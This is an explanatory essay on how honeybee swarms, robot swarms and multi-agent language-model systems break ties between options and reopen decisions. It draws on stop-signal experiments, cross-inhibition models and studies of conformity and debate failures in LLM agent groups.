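The stop signal, a head-butt with a buzz, lasts about a fifth of a second. Biologists first knew the signal from foraging bees, which use it after meeting danger at a food source, on nestmates advertising the same source. In 2012 Thomas Seeley, Kirk Visscher and four colleagues showed that house-hunting scouts use it too.

They first filmed 40 dancers on two swarms. Forty different bees sent a total of 109 stop signals to 23 of these dancers. A sender usually followed the dancer for about three circuits before butting her. The dancers stopped an average of 36 seconds after the first signal, and most then walked quietly over the cluster. In three more swarms, the signals were concentrated near the end of each dance, even when the dance was long. This suggests that the signals end dances, because if they merely built up over time, they would already have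 been common midway through the long ones.

For the main experiment, the researchers took two swarms, one at a time, to an island without natural nest cavities and offered each a pair of identical nest boxes. They marked scouts at one box with pink paint and scouts at the other with yellow. At the swarm, they followed dancers with a camera and microphone and noted the paint colour on every bee that gave a stop signal.

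| Phase | Signals from scouts for the other box | Signals from scouts for the same box |
|---|---|---|
| While the swarm was choosing | 213, from at least 46 bees | 24, from at least 14 bees |
| After piping began | 185, from at least 70 bees | 210, from at least 79 bees |

While the swarms were choosing, 90 percent of the signals came from scouts for the rival site, far more than would be expected from the numbers of marked scouts. Once piping showed that a swarm had chosen, scouts signalled to dancers of both colours roughly in proportion to their numbers. At that stage the signals probably serve to end all dancing, so that the scouts are on the cluster when it takes off.

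Two other swarms had only one box. Before the decision, 26 percent of their dancers received a stop signal, compared with 66 percent in the swarms with two boxes.

These counts come from only four swarms, and the researchers didn't block the signals in any of them. The experiment shows which bees stop which dancers, but it can't show that a swarm without stop signals would stay divided. It also doesn't show how a bee recognises a rival dancer, though she may read the dance or smell the site on the dancer. The evidence that the signals break ties comes from a mathematical model.

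### How inhibition breaks a tie

Let A and B be the shares of scouts that support two equally good sites, and let U be the uncommitted share, so that A + B + U = 1. The model is

dA/dt = gU − aA + rAU − sAB

dB/dt = gU − aB + rBU − sAB

Here g is the rate at which uncommitted scouts discover each site for themselves, a is the rate at which supporters abandon it unprompted, r is the strength of recruitment, and s is the strength of inhibition. Recruitment depends on A × U because a supporter has to meet an uncommitted scout, and inhibition depends on A × B because she has to meet a rival. A scout who loses her commitment joins U.

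Subtracting the second equation from the first shows what happens to a small lead:

d(A − B)/dt = (A − B)(rU − a)

The inhibition term cancels because both camps lose the same number of supporters to it. A lead grows if U is greater than a/r and shrinks if U is smaller. So inhibition works indirectly, by enlarging the pool of uncommitted scouts. When the pool is large enough, recruitment outpaces abandonment, and the camp slightly ahead recruits more of the uncommitted scouts.

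Deadlock breaks at the level of inhibition that raises U to exactly a/r during a tie. Each camp then holds (1 − a/r)/2 of the scouts. Recruitment exactly replaces the supporters that leave unprompted, so discovery has to balance inhibition:

g(a/r) = s × ((1 − a/r)/2)²

Solving for s gives the threshold

s* = 4gar/(r − a)²

Pais, Hogan and colleagues tied these rates to the value v of the two sites in *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making* (2013). Scouts discover and recruit for better sites faster, so g = r = v, and abandon them more slowly, so a = 1/v. The threshold becomes

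s* = 4v³/(v² − 1)²

For two sites of value 2, this is 32/9, or about 3.6. For two sites of value 5, it is 500/576, or about 0.87.

| Value of both sites, v | Inhibition that breaks the tie, s* | Uncommitted share at that point | Largest share both camps can hold once one leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 8.6 | 44% | 56% |
| 2 | 3.6 | 25% | 75% |
| 3 | 1.7 | 11% | 89% |
| 5 | 0.87 | 4% | 96% |
| 10 | 0.41 | 1% | 99% |

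If v is 1 or less, no amount of inhibition breaks the tie.

Cross-inhibition can break a tie without producing a quorum. Between two sites of value 5, an inhibition of 1 ends the deadlock, but the camps settle at 65 and 31 percent of the scouts. The leading camp reaches a quorum of 80 percent only if inhibition is at least 1.6. Between two sites of value 2, no amount of inhibition produces that quorum, because a quarter of the scouts always remain uncommitted. In *A Design Pattern for Decentralised Decision Making*, Reina, Valentini and colleagues (2015) turned these equations into rules for individual agents and found that complete consensus requires an abandonment rate of zero.

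The outcome also depends on which dancers the bees inhibit. The 2012 study modelled bees that convert rivals directly to their own site and bees that give stop signals to any dancer they meet. Both versions end in a lasting tie when the sites are equal. With direct conversion, even a low rate of scouts abandoning sites tends to shrink any lead, because the larger camp has more members to lose.

### Settling for good options and holding out on poor ones

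The threshold falls as v rises, so a swarm with a fixed level of inhibition may settle on one of two equal sites if their value is high but stay divided if it is low. At an inhibition level of 2, the swarm settles on one site only if their value is above about 2.7. If both sites have a value of 5, it picks one at random and ends with 84 percent of its scouts there. If both have a value of 2, about 40 percent of the scouts end up on each site and the rest stay uncommitted.

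Pais and colleagues argue that it makes sense for a swarm to stay deadlocked between two poor sites, since its uncommitted scouts may still find a better one. In one of their simulations, the deadlock lasted until scouts found a better third site, which the swarm then chose. But a swarm can't wait forever, because it lives on the honey its bees carried from the old nest. The researchers suggest that it could gradually raise its inhibition until even two poor sites are good enough for it to choose one.

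Gray, Franci and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to networks of artificial agents in *Multi-agent decision-making dynamics inspired by honeybees*. Each agent slowly adjusts how much attention it pays to its neighbours' opinions, and the researchers proved that the network reaches a unanimous decision. It is less certain that bees behave this way, because rising inhibition in a patient swarm is only a prediction of the model.

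Most contests are between options that differ only a little, and strong inhibition can make a swarm settle on the worse one. Take two sites with values of 5 and 4. If inhibition is 3, the swarm in the model always chooses the better site, which ends with 92 percent of the scouts. When inhibition rises past a point between 6 and 7, a second stable outcome appears in which the worse site holds the majority, and chance events early on can lead the swarm to settle there permanently. The smallest difference that a swarm can reliably detect also grows with the average value of the sites, so 10 and 9 are harder to tell apart than 5 and 4.

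*Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* reports the same tradeoff in simulations of a related model. Stronger signalling sped up decisions but made the swarm worse at telling similar sites apart. Decision time also rose exponentially with the number of sites. Nobody had confirmed these predictions in real swarms when the paper appeared.

### Ties between three or more options

With a third camp C, the lead of A over B changes at the rate

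d(A − B)/dt = (A − B)(rU − a − sC)

Signals from C now inhibit both of the other camps, and they reduce the larger one more. In a three-way tie where each camp holds a share x, the flows balance when gU + x(rU − a) = 2sx². A small lead grows only if rU − a is greater than sx. Both conditions can hold only if xr is greater than g, and since x is less than a third, recruitment has to be more than three times as strong as discovery. The model of Pais and colleagues sets the two rates equal, so no constant level of inhibition can break a tie between three equal sites in that model, as *Model of the best-of-N nest-site selection process in honeybees* (Reina, Marshall and colleagues, 2016) proves.

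They propose strengthening recruitment and inhibition together, relative to independent discovery and abandonment. The signalling needed to rule out deadlock grows roughly with the square of the number of equal options, but signalling that strong can let the swarm settle on an inferior site even when the best one is twice as good. They suggest starting with little signalling, which favours any clearly superior option, and increasing it only if the contest stays close.

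The shop's agents start with three possible causes: the release, the database and the payment firm. If supporters of all three object to one another from the beginning, those who blame the payment firm could keep the other two camps tied, even though their own cause has little chance of winning. The agents would do better to rule out the weakest cause first and let only the remaining two camps challenge each other.

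### Copying or pausing in robot swarms

Zakir and colleagues compared cross-inhibition with direct switching, a simple form of copying, in simulations of 100 robots and in 24 runs with 50 real ones. In the main task, the swarm had to decide whether red or blue tiles were more common on the floor. Under direct switching, a robot adopted any conflicting opinion it received, while under cross-inhibition it first became uncommitted. Andreagiovanni Reina, who led the research, calls this "a moment of indecision" in AlphaGalileo's *Bee-inspired algorithm helps robot swarms reach consensus*.

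The researchers disturbed the exchange of opinions in ways that could favour either colour. Some robots might ignore every message, some messages might be altered on the way, and robots might sometimes rely on the single tile beneath them instead of their neighbours' opinions. All three have the same effect in the model, because a share of updates no longer reflects the swarm's opinions.

With 52 percent of the tiles in one colour, direct switching lost its stable majority once more than about 5 percent of updates came from such sources. Cross-inhibition kept a clear majority up to about 17 percent. That limit rose to about 40 percent when robots also became uncommitted after a disturbance, instead of switching straight to the other colour.

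The difference follows from the equations. When two options are equally good, direct switching moves as many robots one way as the other, so a small outside influence determines where the swarm ends up. Under cross-inhibition, a lead grows as long as some robots are uncommitted. In one test, the options differed by 8 percent in quality, and only one update in twenty came from outside the swarm. When three-quarters of those outside updates favoured the worse option, direct switching left the swarm about evenly split.

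| | Direct switching | Cross-inhibition |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slower, especially in large swarms | Faster, with little change as swarms grow |
| Cohesion | Weak majorities once there are disturbances | Clear majorities over a wide range of disturbances |
| Accuracy | Usually higher without disturbances | Sometimes settles on the worse option |
| Typical failure | The swarm can't decide | The swarm decides wrongly |

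Direct switching still looked more accurate in some disturbed conditions, partly because of how accuracy was measured. The swarm stayed close to an even split, leaning towards the better option, and chance swings occasionally carried it past the 75 percent mark that counted as a decision. Cross-inhibition became more accurate under moderate disturbance, because the disturbance removed the stable majority for the worse option but left the one for the better option intact. In larger swarms, cross-inhibition also chose the worse option less often.

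Zakir and colleagues recommend cross-inhibition for swarms that have to act without human help. Direct switching may be better when the robots report to an operator, because the operator can tell from a slim majority that the choice is difficult. Cross-inhibition hides that difficulty by turning a close contest into a large majority. If the shop's agents used cross-inhibition, the system should record how they were split beforehand and show the engineer both that split and the final one.

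Robots needn't respond to every contradiction. In *Non-linear inhibitory responses enhance performance in collective decision-making*, March-Pons, Pastor-Satorras and Miguel modelled bees that largely ignore stop signals until about a third of the swarm is sending them, based on the observation that dancers stop only after several signals. In simulations with 1,000 bees and sites of quality 9 and 10, this threshold helped the swarm decide faster and left fewer bees with the losing site, but the swarm chose the better site less often. The first group to reach a third of the swarm began to suppress the other, even if it had reached that size by luck. Accuracy fell less when the bees' response to stop signals was more gradual.

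The researchers combined the results in one score, which multiplies the winning camp's share by the chance of picking the better site and divides by the time taken. The threshold scored higher in nearly all conditions, particularly when the sites were similar. But on this measure, halving the decision time makes up for halving the chance of being right. That trade-off may be reasonable for two nearly equal nests, but it would be a poor way to score a diagnosis. The study used no robots or real bees.

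### Returning an agent to "undecided"

For language models, the counterpart of a stop signal could be an objection that makes an agent give up its answer without giving it a new one.

1. An agent that disagrees with another sends it one piece of evidence, such as a log entry, without saying which cause it favours.
2. The program marks the recipient as undecided and stops counting its vote towards any quorum.
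3. The recipient opens the log itself, in a fresh context that contains the evidence but not the earlier argument.
4. It answers again, and may return to its original view.

The fresh context matters because an agent told to consider itself undecided can still read its old answer in the transcript and defend it, whereas a bee that stops dancing no longer promotes its site.

Cross-inhibition helps because a challenged agent looks at the evidence again. Suppose ten of the shop's agents are split five to five between the release and the database, and the shop needs eight to agree. In each exchange, one agent challenges a randomly chosen rival. If the rival adopts the challenger's answer without doing so, either camp is equally likely to gain a member. The group then takes nine exchanges on average to reach eight and is wrong half the time.

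Suppose the challenged agent goes back to the logs and finds the right cause with probability 0.7. An agent with the wrong answer then corrects it 70 percent of the time, and an agent with the right answer switches to the wrong one 30 percent of the time. The right camp has to make a net gain of three members before the wrong one does, so the chance of error is 7.3 percent, the same as for a vote that stops at a lead of three. This takes about 13 checks on average, because half of them only confirm the agent's earlier answer. Rechecking helps only if the evidence points to the right cause and agents can interpret it correctly. If they are right only 40 percent of the time when they look again, perhaps because the log is misleading, the group ends up wrong 77 percent of the time.

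No published experiment appears to have tested this rule directly in a debate between language models. In *Waggle*, Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents that can revise a commitment when conflicting evidence arrives, which is a related ability. The closest evidence on what an objection should contain comes from *Neuro-Inspired Inhibitory Message Passing for Accurate and Token-Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Siboni, Springer and Rostami, 2026), whose method inhibits repeated evidence instead of rival commitments.

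Siboni and colleagues put a simple program between the agents. When an agent's message restates evidence that the agent holds, the program forwards the original sentence, once per round, to every agent that doesn't have it. It leaves out the sender's reasoning and answer. The program recognises restated evidence by matching rare words, so it needs no further calls to a model.

In tests of two small open models on three sets of hidden profiles and similar tasks, the method raised accuracy by 39 to 77 percentage points over ordinary debate and used 10 to 46 percent fewer tokens. Two commercial models also improved on one of the sets, GPT-6 Luna by 63 points and Claude Haiku 5.5 by 59.

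One comparison is directly relevant to objections. In groups of 16, agents that received only evidence were right 88 percent of the time with either of the small models. When the program also passed on the senders' reasoning and answers, accuracy fell to 44 percent with one model and 54 percent with the other. Accuracy also fell sharply in a related test, where the program forwarded each fact in the sender's own words instead of the original sentence. Most of these reworded sentences came from agents that were arguing for a wrong answer at the time.

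That result supports leaving the objector's answer out of an objection. It doesn't show that an undecided state helps, because the agents in these experiments kept their previous messages and could change their answers in any round. The result may also be weaker when all the agents start with the same evidence, since they then have less to pass on.

### When inhibition silences the right answer

Strong inhibition favours the larger side. Suppose nine agents blame the release, one blames the database, and each agent sends one objection to a rival every round. The lone agent receives nine objections a round, while each of the others receives one every nine rounds on average. If only the lone agent has opened the connection history, the group may silence the one member that could have corrected it. This danger is greatest in hidden profiles, where the facts that point to the right answer are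 held by only some members.

A designer can reduce this danger by counting pieces of evidence instead of objectors. If all nine agents cite the release time, the program should send that fact to the lone agent once, and only if the agent hasn't already seen it. The program should send the lone agent's log entry to all nine and keep that evidence in the shared record while the lone agent is undecided, so the others can check it even if the agent changes its mind.

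Requiring new evidence for each objection would also stop a stubborn agent from keeping the rest of the group permanently undecided, but it wouldn't protect against false evidence. Siboni and colleagues found that a planted false sentence lowered accuracy, because their program doesn't check whether the facts it forwards are true and can't withdraw them later.

A more basic objection is that agents able to state reasons may not need such a blunt signal. A dancing bee can't learn from a stop signal what is wrong with her site. A language-model agent can point out that connections ran out four minutes before the first failed purchase, and another agent can confirm this and change its answer immediately. Requiring the second agent to become undecided first adds a step and may lead it to discard a sound judgement because of a weak objection. The extra step is most useful when agents tend to adopt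 each other's answers without checking, and adds little when they already check.

Software also has easier ways to break some ties. Bees need inhibition because no bee can count the whole swarm and announce a winner, as a program can. If either option would do, as in a choice between 300 and 400 connections, the program can pick one at random. A designer can reproduce the bees' reluctance to settle for poor options by setting a minimum standard of evidence. If two diagnoses are both weakly supported, the true cause may not be on the list, and the agents should look for other causes instead of raising the inhibition until one of the two wins.

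Even when the answer matters, it may be better to repeat the whole vote than to challenge agents one at a time. Suppose all ten agents in the five-to-five example recheck the logs together, repeatedly, until eight agree. If each check is independent and right 70 percent of the time, they need 2.6 rounds on average and end up wrong 0.4 percent of the time. This takes about 26 checks instead of 13, but it finishes in less than three minutes. With sales of $100 a minute at stake, the shop should prefer the repeated vote unless computation is very expensive. Both figures are optimistic, because real checks won't be fully independent.

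Individual objections make more sense when checks are slow or costly and new evidence affects only some of the agents. For example, if one agent finds the connection history, agents that blamed the release because of its timing should recheck, while those that already have the history can keep their answers. To test whether the undecided state itself helps, an experimenter could give three groups the same new evidence and the same number of model calls. Agents in the first group would adopt the objector's answer, those in the second would recheck while keeping their current answer, and those in the third would recheck from "undecided". The questions should include some where the minority is right at the start, because inhibition is most likely to do harm there.

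## Reopening a commitment when new evidence arrives

The inhibition that helps a group settle on one option can also keep it there after new evidence arrives. Suppose the shop's agents have agreed to undo the release, and one of them then finds the record showing that database connections ran out before the first failed purchase. The group needs a way to drop its decision, but making that easy may also lead it to drop correct decisions.

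### Bees at feeders that change places

A swarm picks a nest once, but a settled colony keeps gathering nectar from flowers whose yield changes. Bidari, Peleg and Kilpatrick (2019), in *Social inhibition maintains adaptivity and consensus of honeybees foraging in dynamic environments*, modelled a colony with two feeders. One feeder is twice as rich as the other, and the two swap quality every T minutes. They compared four ways foragers might stop one another.

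| Form of inhibition | What happens when two foragers meet | Result in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Direct switching | A bee from the better feeder converts one from the worse feeder | Most food in most settings |
| Self-inhibition | If both use the same feeder, one stops foraging | Slightly ahead when the feeders swap very fast |
| Discriminate stop signals | If they use different feeders, one stops foraging | Nearly level with direct switching at T = 100, behind it at T = 5 when food is poor |
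| Indiscriminate stop signals | One stops foraging, whichever feeders they use | Clearly the least food at T = 100 |

Direct switching probably does best because a converted bee keeps foraging. Under the other three forms, a stopped bee becomes uncommitted and has to find a feeder again or follow a recruiter. Strong discriminate stop signals can also trap the colony at the formerly rich feeder, because the many bees there silence the few reporting that the other one is now better. In a real colony, chance fluctuations might break this deadlock.

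A colony's yield depends on how many bees end up at the better feeder and how fast they get there. If c is the share that eventually gathers there and v is the speed at which the colony approaches that share after a swap, the yield is roughly proportional to

c + (1 − 2c)(1 − e^(−vT)) / (vT)

If the feeders swap every 100 minutes, a colony with c = 0.99 and v = 0.04 per minute scores 0.75. A colony with c = 0.90 that moves five times as fast scores 0.86, so it gathers about 15 percent more food despite its weaker agreement. Recruitment tends to raise c but lower v. With a single feeder that switched on and off, the best strategies used no recruitment, because recruitment kept bees at the feeder after the food had gone.

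Zakir and colleagues found that direct switching coped badly with disturbances in robot swarms, which seems to contradict this result. But their robots adopted any conflicting opinion they received, while in the foraging model only bees from the better feeder convert others. Copying works well when the bee being copied has current, accurate information. Unlike a swarm, foragers also don't need to agree on one site. The foraging result is a model's prediction, not an observation of bees. Nest scouts seem to switch each other directly only rarely, and Bidari and colleagues knew of no foraging experiment that had reported self-inhibition.

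Ants can revise their choice of nest. Anna Dornhaus and colleagues reported in 2004 that rock ant colonies left an intact nest when they found a better one. Nigel Franks and colleagues reported in 2007 that colonies could sometimes change their target after a move had begun. Because ants carry their nestmates one at a time, a colony that changes its target early wastes only a few trips.

When feeders swap, the bees' old reports become misleading, but the cause of an outage like the shop's usually stays the same while the evidence about it grows. Agents that track prices or traffic should therefore discard old votes, whereas agents that diagnose a fault should keep the old votes that still rest on sound evidence and add new ones.

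### Waggle's expiring traces

In Waggle, Zou and colleagues gave language-model agents both fading support and a way to reopen commitments. Every agent runs the same small model, trained to imitate GPT-4o's decisions. An agent sees its own evidence, its current commitment and short records, called traces, from its neighbours. Each trace contains a claim and scores for novelty, support and conflict, and lasts at most eight steps. An agent that passes on a trace can't raise the scores and must shorten the trace's life, so a claim disappears unless an agent renews it from fresh evidence.

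An agent that meets conflicting evidence can challenge a claim and withdraw its own commitment. A fixed program checks each challenge first. In ten runs of a task where agents pursue a target, the agents proposed 170 challenges, and the program blocked 118 of them because the agent's own view contained no conflict to support them.

Zou and colleagues tested reopening by letting groups of 32 or 64 agents commit and then introducing evidence against the commitment. In the pursuit task, they moved the target. In the other task, agents had to combine their private data, and the conflicting data arrived late. A group recovered if it reopened its old commitment in response to the conflicting evidence and then formed a new one based on that evidence. The table compares ways of making the agents' decisions, with everything else the same.

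| Source of each agent's decisions | Groups that recovered | Average rounds to recover |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38 of 40 | 4.0 |
| Waggle's trained model | 36 of 40 | 4.5 |
| The same small model without training | 23 of 40 | 8.5 |
| Fixed hand-written rules | 14 of 40 | 10.5 |
| Private evidence only, without messages | 1 of 40 | – |

The hand-written rules also allowed agents to reopen commitments, yet most of those groups failed. A group therefore also needs good judgement about when and how to reopen them. When the researchers stopped traces from fading, 33 of 40 groups still recovered, but they took about four rounds longer. No group recovered without conflict handling or with irreversible commitments. Those two results are partly true by definition, because a group could recover only if a conflict reopened its commitment.

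Recovery also depended on messages arriving. When a fifth of them were lost, 30 of 40 groups recovered. A more serious limit is that the tests assumed honest agents and accurate observations, so they did not measure how often a false report would make a group abandon a correct commitment. Zou and colleagues warn that in open settings, agents could mistake an untrusted observation for a verified conflict.

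### Openness to correction is openness to error

Anthropic tested how models handle false reports. In each episode, a listening agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it couldn't observe. Four scripted scouts reported on overlapping parts of that world, and one lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered. Nobody warned the listener, but it could in principle identify the liar because the false reports would eventually contradict honest ones.

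The researchers compared the listeners with two rules, one that averages all reports and one that ignores a scout once two others have exposed it. Newer models came closer to the second rule. As lying became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62 percent, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85 percent. Anthropic points out that more scepticism in general would not be a good remedy, because in a hidden profile the group has to believe the one member who holds the decisive fact.

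In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) measured resistance and receptivity to peers' answers in 23 open models. Each model answered a question alone, then again after reading answers attributed to several peers. Resistance is the share of its right answers that a model keeps when all the peers agree on a wrong one. Receptivity is the share of its wrong answers that it corrects when all the peers are right.

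On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, resistance averaged 75 percent and receptivity 60 percent. On SimpleQA, which tests recall of facts that a model can't work out, the figures were 18 and 94 percent. Hussain and Nielbo then tried five instructions meant to reduce conformity. Every instruction that clearly raised resistance also lowered receptivity. Plotted against each other, the average results fell close to a straight line, which explained between 80 and 90 percent of the variation. One instruction was written to avoid the trade-off by asking models to decide on the merits, but its results fell on the line too.

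An instruction on this line can still be useful if agents are right often enough when they disagree with their peers. Let x be the share of disputes in which the agent is right and its peers are wrong, and y the share in which the reverse is true. The instruction changes accuracy by

x × (change in resistance) + y × (change in receptivity)

so it helps only if x/y is greater than the loss in receptivity divided by the gain in resistance. The table applies this to the results on MMLU.

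| Instruction | Change in resistance, points | Change in receptivity, points | x/y needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question distillation | +5.1 | −5.8 | 1.1 |
| Reflection | +7.9 | −15.3 | 1.9 |
| Empowered persona | +4.5 | −9.5 | 2.1 |
| Deciding on the merits | +4.9 | −10.7 | 2.2 |

Reflection therefore helps only if a lone agent is right nearly twice as often as the unanimous peers who contradict it. That could happen when the peers share a misleading log, but it would be a poor assumption in general. The fifth instruction, devil's advocate, added a peer who disagreed with the majority but was also wrong, and it had no clear effect on resistance. A dissenter who gave the right answer reduced conformity by 7.5 points, so what the dissenter says seems to matter more than the presence of dissent.

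Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, argue that wrong peers have more influence than right ones. They showed four small models the answers of six simulated peers. When the peers were unanimously wrong, the models abandoned 62.9 percent of their right answers, up from 15.6 percent when the peers were divided. When the peers were unanimously right, the models corrected only 51.5 percent of their wrong answers, up from 32.7 percent when the peers were divided.

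The true difference is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Qu and colleagues note that the questions a model first gets wrong are likely to be harder. Their divided panel also gave the right answer three votes and each wrong answer one, so it already encouraged correction. In Hussain and Nielbo's study, which used larger models, unanimous peers corrected wrong answers more often than they overturned right ones on all three sets of questions. On MMLU, they corrected 60 percent of wrong answers and overturned 23 percent of right ones. Models are therefore not always easier to mislead than to correct, but a group that reopens its decision whenever members object runs a serious risk of being misled.

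### Does conditional trust avoid the trade-off?

An agent might improve both resistance and receptivity if it trusted peers only when it had a reason to. Hussain and Nielbo found one case where this worked, when they asked models to reason through each question before answering, with the peers' answers still in view. Resistance rose by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6 on subjects where a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics, but neither changed significantly on subjects that depend on recall.

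The researchers divided the subjects after seeing a similar pattern across their datasets, which weakens the result somewhat, although an independent rater classified 56 of the 57 subjects the same way. They attribute the result to the model gaining evidence that doesn't come from its peers when it works out the answer. They expect searches and software tools to work even better, since these don't rely on the model's own reasoning, but they haven't tested this. The shop's agents can get this kind of outside evidence by opening the logs.

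However, an agent with enough evidence to answer correctly can still adopt another agent's mistake. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of agents in which the second had its own evidence and also read the first one's answer. The message turned 11 percent of the second agent's otherwise right answers into wrong ones, and 32 percent in the worst combination of model and task. In 77 of 82 examined cases, the second agent had adopted the first one's exact mistake. Telling the agent to put the evidence first didn't help, nor did letting it answer before it read the message. Pointing to the exact location of the error helped most, and a general warning helped less. An objection should therefore name the record to check, and the program should confirm that the recipient opened it.

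*Under the Influence* (2026) also finds that models can judge an adviser's plan accurately and still trust the adviser too readily. Both interventions it tested made models more vigilant.

Agents can also base trust on their peers' track records. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave small models two peers, one that had been right in all five previous rounds and one that had been wrong in all five. After training, the models made good use of the peers' answers but largely ignored their records. When the researchers made the reliable peer wrong and the unreliable one right in the last round, accuracy mostly changed little, though it would have dropped sharply if the models had trusted the peer with the better record.

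Zhou and colleagues address this by having the model profile each peer from the history alone, before it sees the new question. Even without training, this raised one model's accuracy on programming problems from 50 to 76 percent. But a peer that is always right is an easy case. An agent that is right 60 percent of the time has an 8 percent chance of giving five right answers in a row, while one that is right 90 percent of the time has a 41 percent chance of making at least one mistake in five. An agent that relies on a peer's record will also follow that peer when the peer is wrong. Records are even less useful to the shop if all its agents run on the same model, because their records will tend to be similar.

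Another approach is to control which peers each agent reads. In *Group Perspective Matters*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to choose these peers based on how similar the agents' answers and reasoning were. With Qwen3-8B, this method averaged 72 percent on mathematics, compared with 65 percent for ordinary debate, and used about a third as many tokens. The gain suggests that selective reading helps overall, but the main results don't show how much of it came from agents resisting wrong answers and how much from accepting correct ones.

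Evidence that an agent can check is the best-supported basis for trust, provided the agent does check it. A source's track record is a reasonable fallback for claims the agent can't check. Stronger models may also do better on both problems without special rules, since Mythos 5 did well in the lying-scout test and its groups did well on hidden profiles.

### Triggers for reopening

Suppose a commitment is wrong with probability x, and the group can replace it with a fresh vote that is wrong with probability w. If the vote costs d and an error costs E, keeping the commitment costs xE on average and voting again costs d + wE. Reopening is worthwhile if

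x > w + d/E

For the shop, d is $100 and E is $2,000, so d/E is 0.05. If a single agent with an accuracy of 0.7 reviews the commitment, the review is worthwhile only if the commitment has at least a 35 percent chance of being wrong. If nine such agents vote independently, the majority errs 10 percent of the time, and the threshold falls to 15 percent.

Nine independent agents that have reached a quorum of seven are wrong less than 1 percent of the time. To raise the chance of error to 15 percent, a new fact would have to be about 19 times as likely when the diagnosis is wrong as when it is right. The connection record might meet that standard, but an agent repeating its doubts would not. These figures don't apply if all nine agents relied on the same misleading log.

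Gong and colleagues' experiments show why a trigger has to be reliable. Removing the first agent's message improved the second agent's accuracy by 2 to 11 points when the message was wrong, but reduced it by 21 to 25 points when the message was right. To do more good than harm, a program that removed suspect messages would therefore need to be right roughly 66 percent of the time on database queries and 94 percent on one set of factual questions.

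A program can detect the following triggers without judging who argues best.

| Trigger | How the program detects it | What the group does |
|---|---|---|
| A failed check | Purchases still fail five minutes after the agents undo the release | Stops further repairs and reviews every cause |
| A new fact that no endorser had seen | A log entry is missing from the action logs of all the agents that endorsed the diagnosis | Sends the entry to every endorser, and each checks it before voting again |
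| An expired endorsement | The number of valid endorsements falls below the quorum | Asks only the agents whose endorsements have expired to recheck |

A failed check is usually the strongest evidence because it compares the diagnosis with what actually happened. But a correct repair can take time to work or fail for another reason, so the agents should decide beforehand what result they expect and when. They also need a simple test of whether a new fact is relevant, or every line in a busy log would reopen the decision. The test could require the agent that submits the fact to say which cause it counts against and how.

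An expired endorsement means only that nobody has confirmed the diagnosis recently, so the program should ask for a recheck before it removes the diagnosis from consideration. Greater confidence or more supporters shouldn't trigger a reopening unless they come with new evidence. Otherwise, the group could follow the majority back into the kind of lock-in that sealed votes are meant to prevent.

### A limit on changes of mind

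Even with good triggers, a group can switch back and forth between diagnoses. Suppose that after each objection one agent rechecks the logs and is right 70 percent of the time, and the group adopts whatever it finds. Ten objections would cost $1,000 and change the diagnosis about four times, but the final answer would be right only 70 percent of the time, because each check replaces the earlier findings.

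The group can avoid this by adding new votes to the old ones. It commits when one cause leads by k votes and switches only if the other cause later leads by k. If each vote is independently right with probability p and wrong with probability q, the chance that further voting ever overturns a correct commitment is (q/p)^(2k). Overturning a wrong commitment takes 2k/(p − q) new votes on average. The table gives the results for p = 0.7.

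| Lead k | Chance of ever overturning a right commitment | Average new votes needed to overturn a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 5 |
| 2 | 3.4% | 10 |
| 3 | 0.6% | 15 |

A lead of 3 protects correct commitments well, and ten agents voting in parallel could overturn a wrong one in about two minutes. But if a misleading log lowers p to 0.4, continued voting will eventually overturn every correct commitment. The program should also remove old votes that relied on a record the agents now know to be false, so that new votes don't have to outweigh them.

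A fixed limit on reopenings helps when these assumptions fail. The shop could allow two reopenings per outage, the second only if an agent brings evidence from a log that nobody had opened. After that, the system would call the engineer, which is as much of a burden as ten more one-minute checks.

The limit on reopenings should apply to new votes, not to stopping a harmful repair. If errors increase after the agents raise the connection limit, any agent should be able to halt the change and call the engineer, even if the group has used both reopenings.

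## Finding and testing for these failures in a pipeline

The shop's agents now have a quorum, a stopping rule and triggers for reopening a decision, but the designer still has to find out whether these work together. A group that copied an answer can look the same from outside as one that checked the evidence, so the designer needs detailed logs and test runs on questions with known answers.

### Failures in 3,211 recorded debates

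In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (October 2026), Pitre, Hou and colleagues counted what goes wrong in such groups. They ran teams of language models on 7,300 tasks, of which 3,543 ended in a wrong answer, and analysed the 3,211 failures that had lasted more than one round. The tasks covered finance, medicine, ethics, general knowledge, multi-step questions and programming. Most teams had three, five or seven agents, built on open models ranging in size from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-OSS-120B. Some had tools, assigned roles or a supervisor.

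A small language model, GPT-5.4-nano, summarised each failed debate and tagged its faults with supporting evidence. The researchers then used programs and further model calls to sort the tags into a common set of labels. Premature consensus, in which agents agree without checking the answer independently, appeared in 1,913 debates (60 percent). Of these, 571 also received the narrower label "anchor-driven lock-in", where an early answer fixes the direction of the debate. In 834 debates (26 percent), answers kept switching or splitting without settling. A debate could have several labels, so the counts overlap.

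To check the automatic labels, three people annotated each of 200 failed debates. The automatic labels scored 0.84 out of 1 against the agreed human labels, on a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly added labels. The annotators' own labels overlapped by 73 percent, so the automatic labels seem about as reliable as the task allows.

It is less clear whether the labelled behaviour caused the failures. On the six sets of questions that didn't involve programming, premature consensus appeared in 71 percent of failed debates but only 20 percent of successful ones. However, the researchers wrote the prompt for labelling failed debates on the assumption that something had gone wrong, and left the result out of the prompt for successful debates. In another part of the study, they hid the outcomes of 304 debates from the labelling model, half of them right and half wrong on the same questions.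 The model found premature consensus in 134, split almost evenly between right and wrong debates. Agents may agree early in many debates, including ones that reach the right answer.

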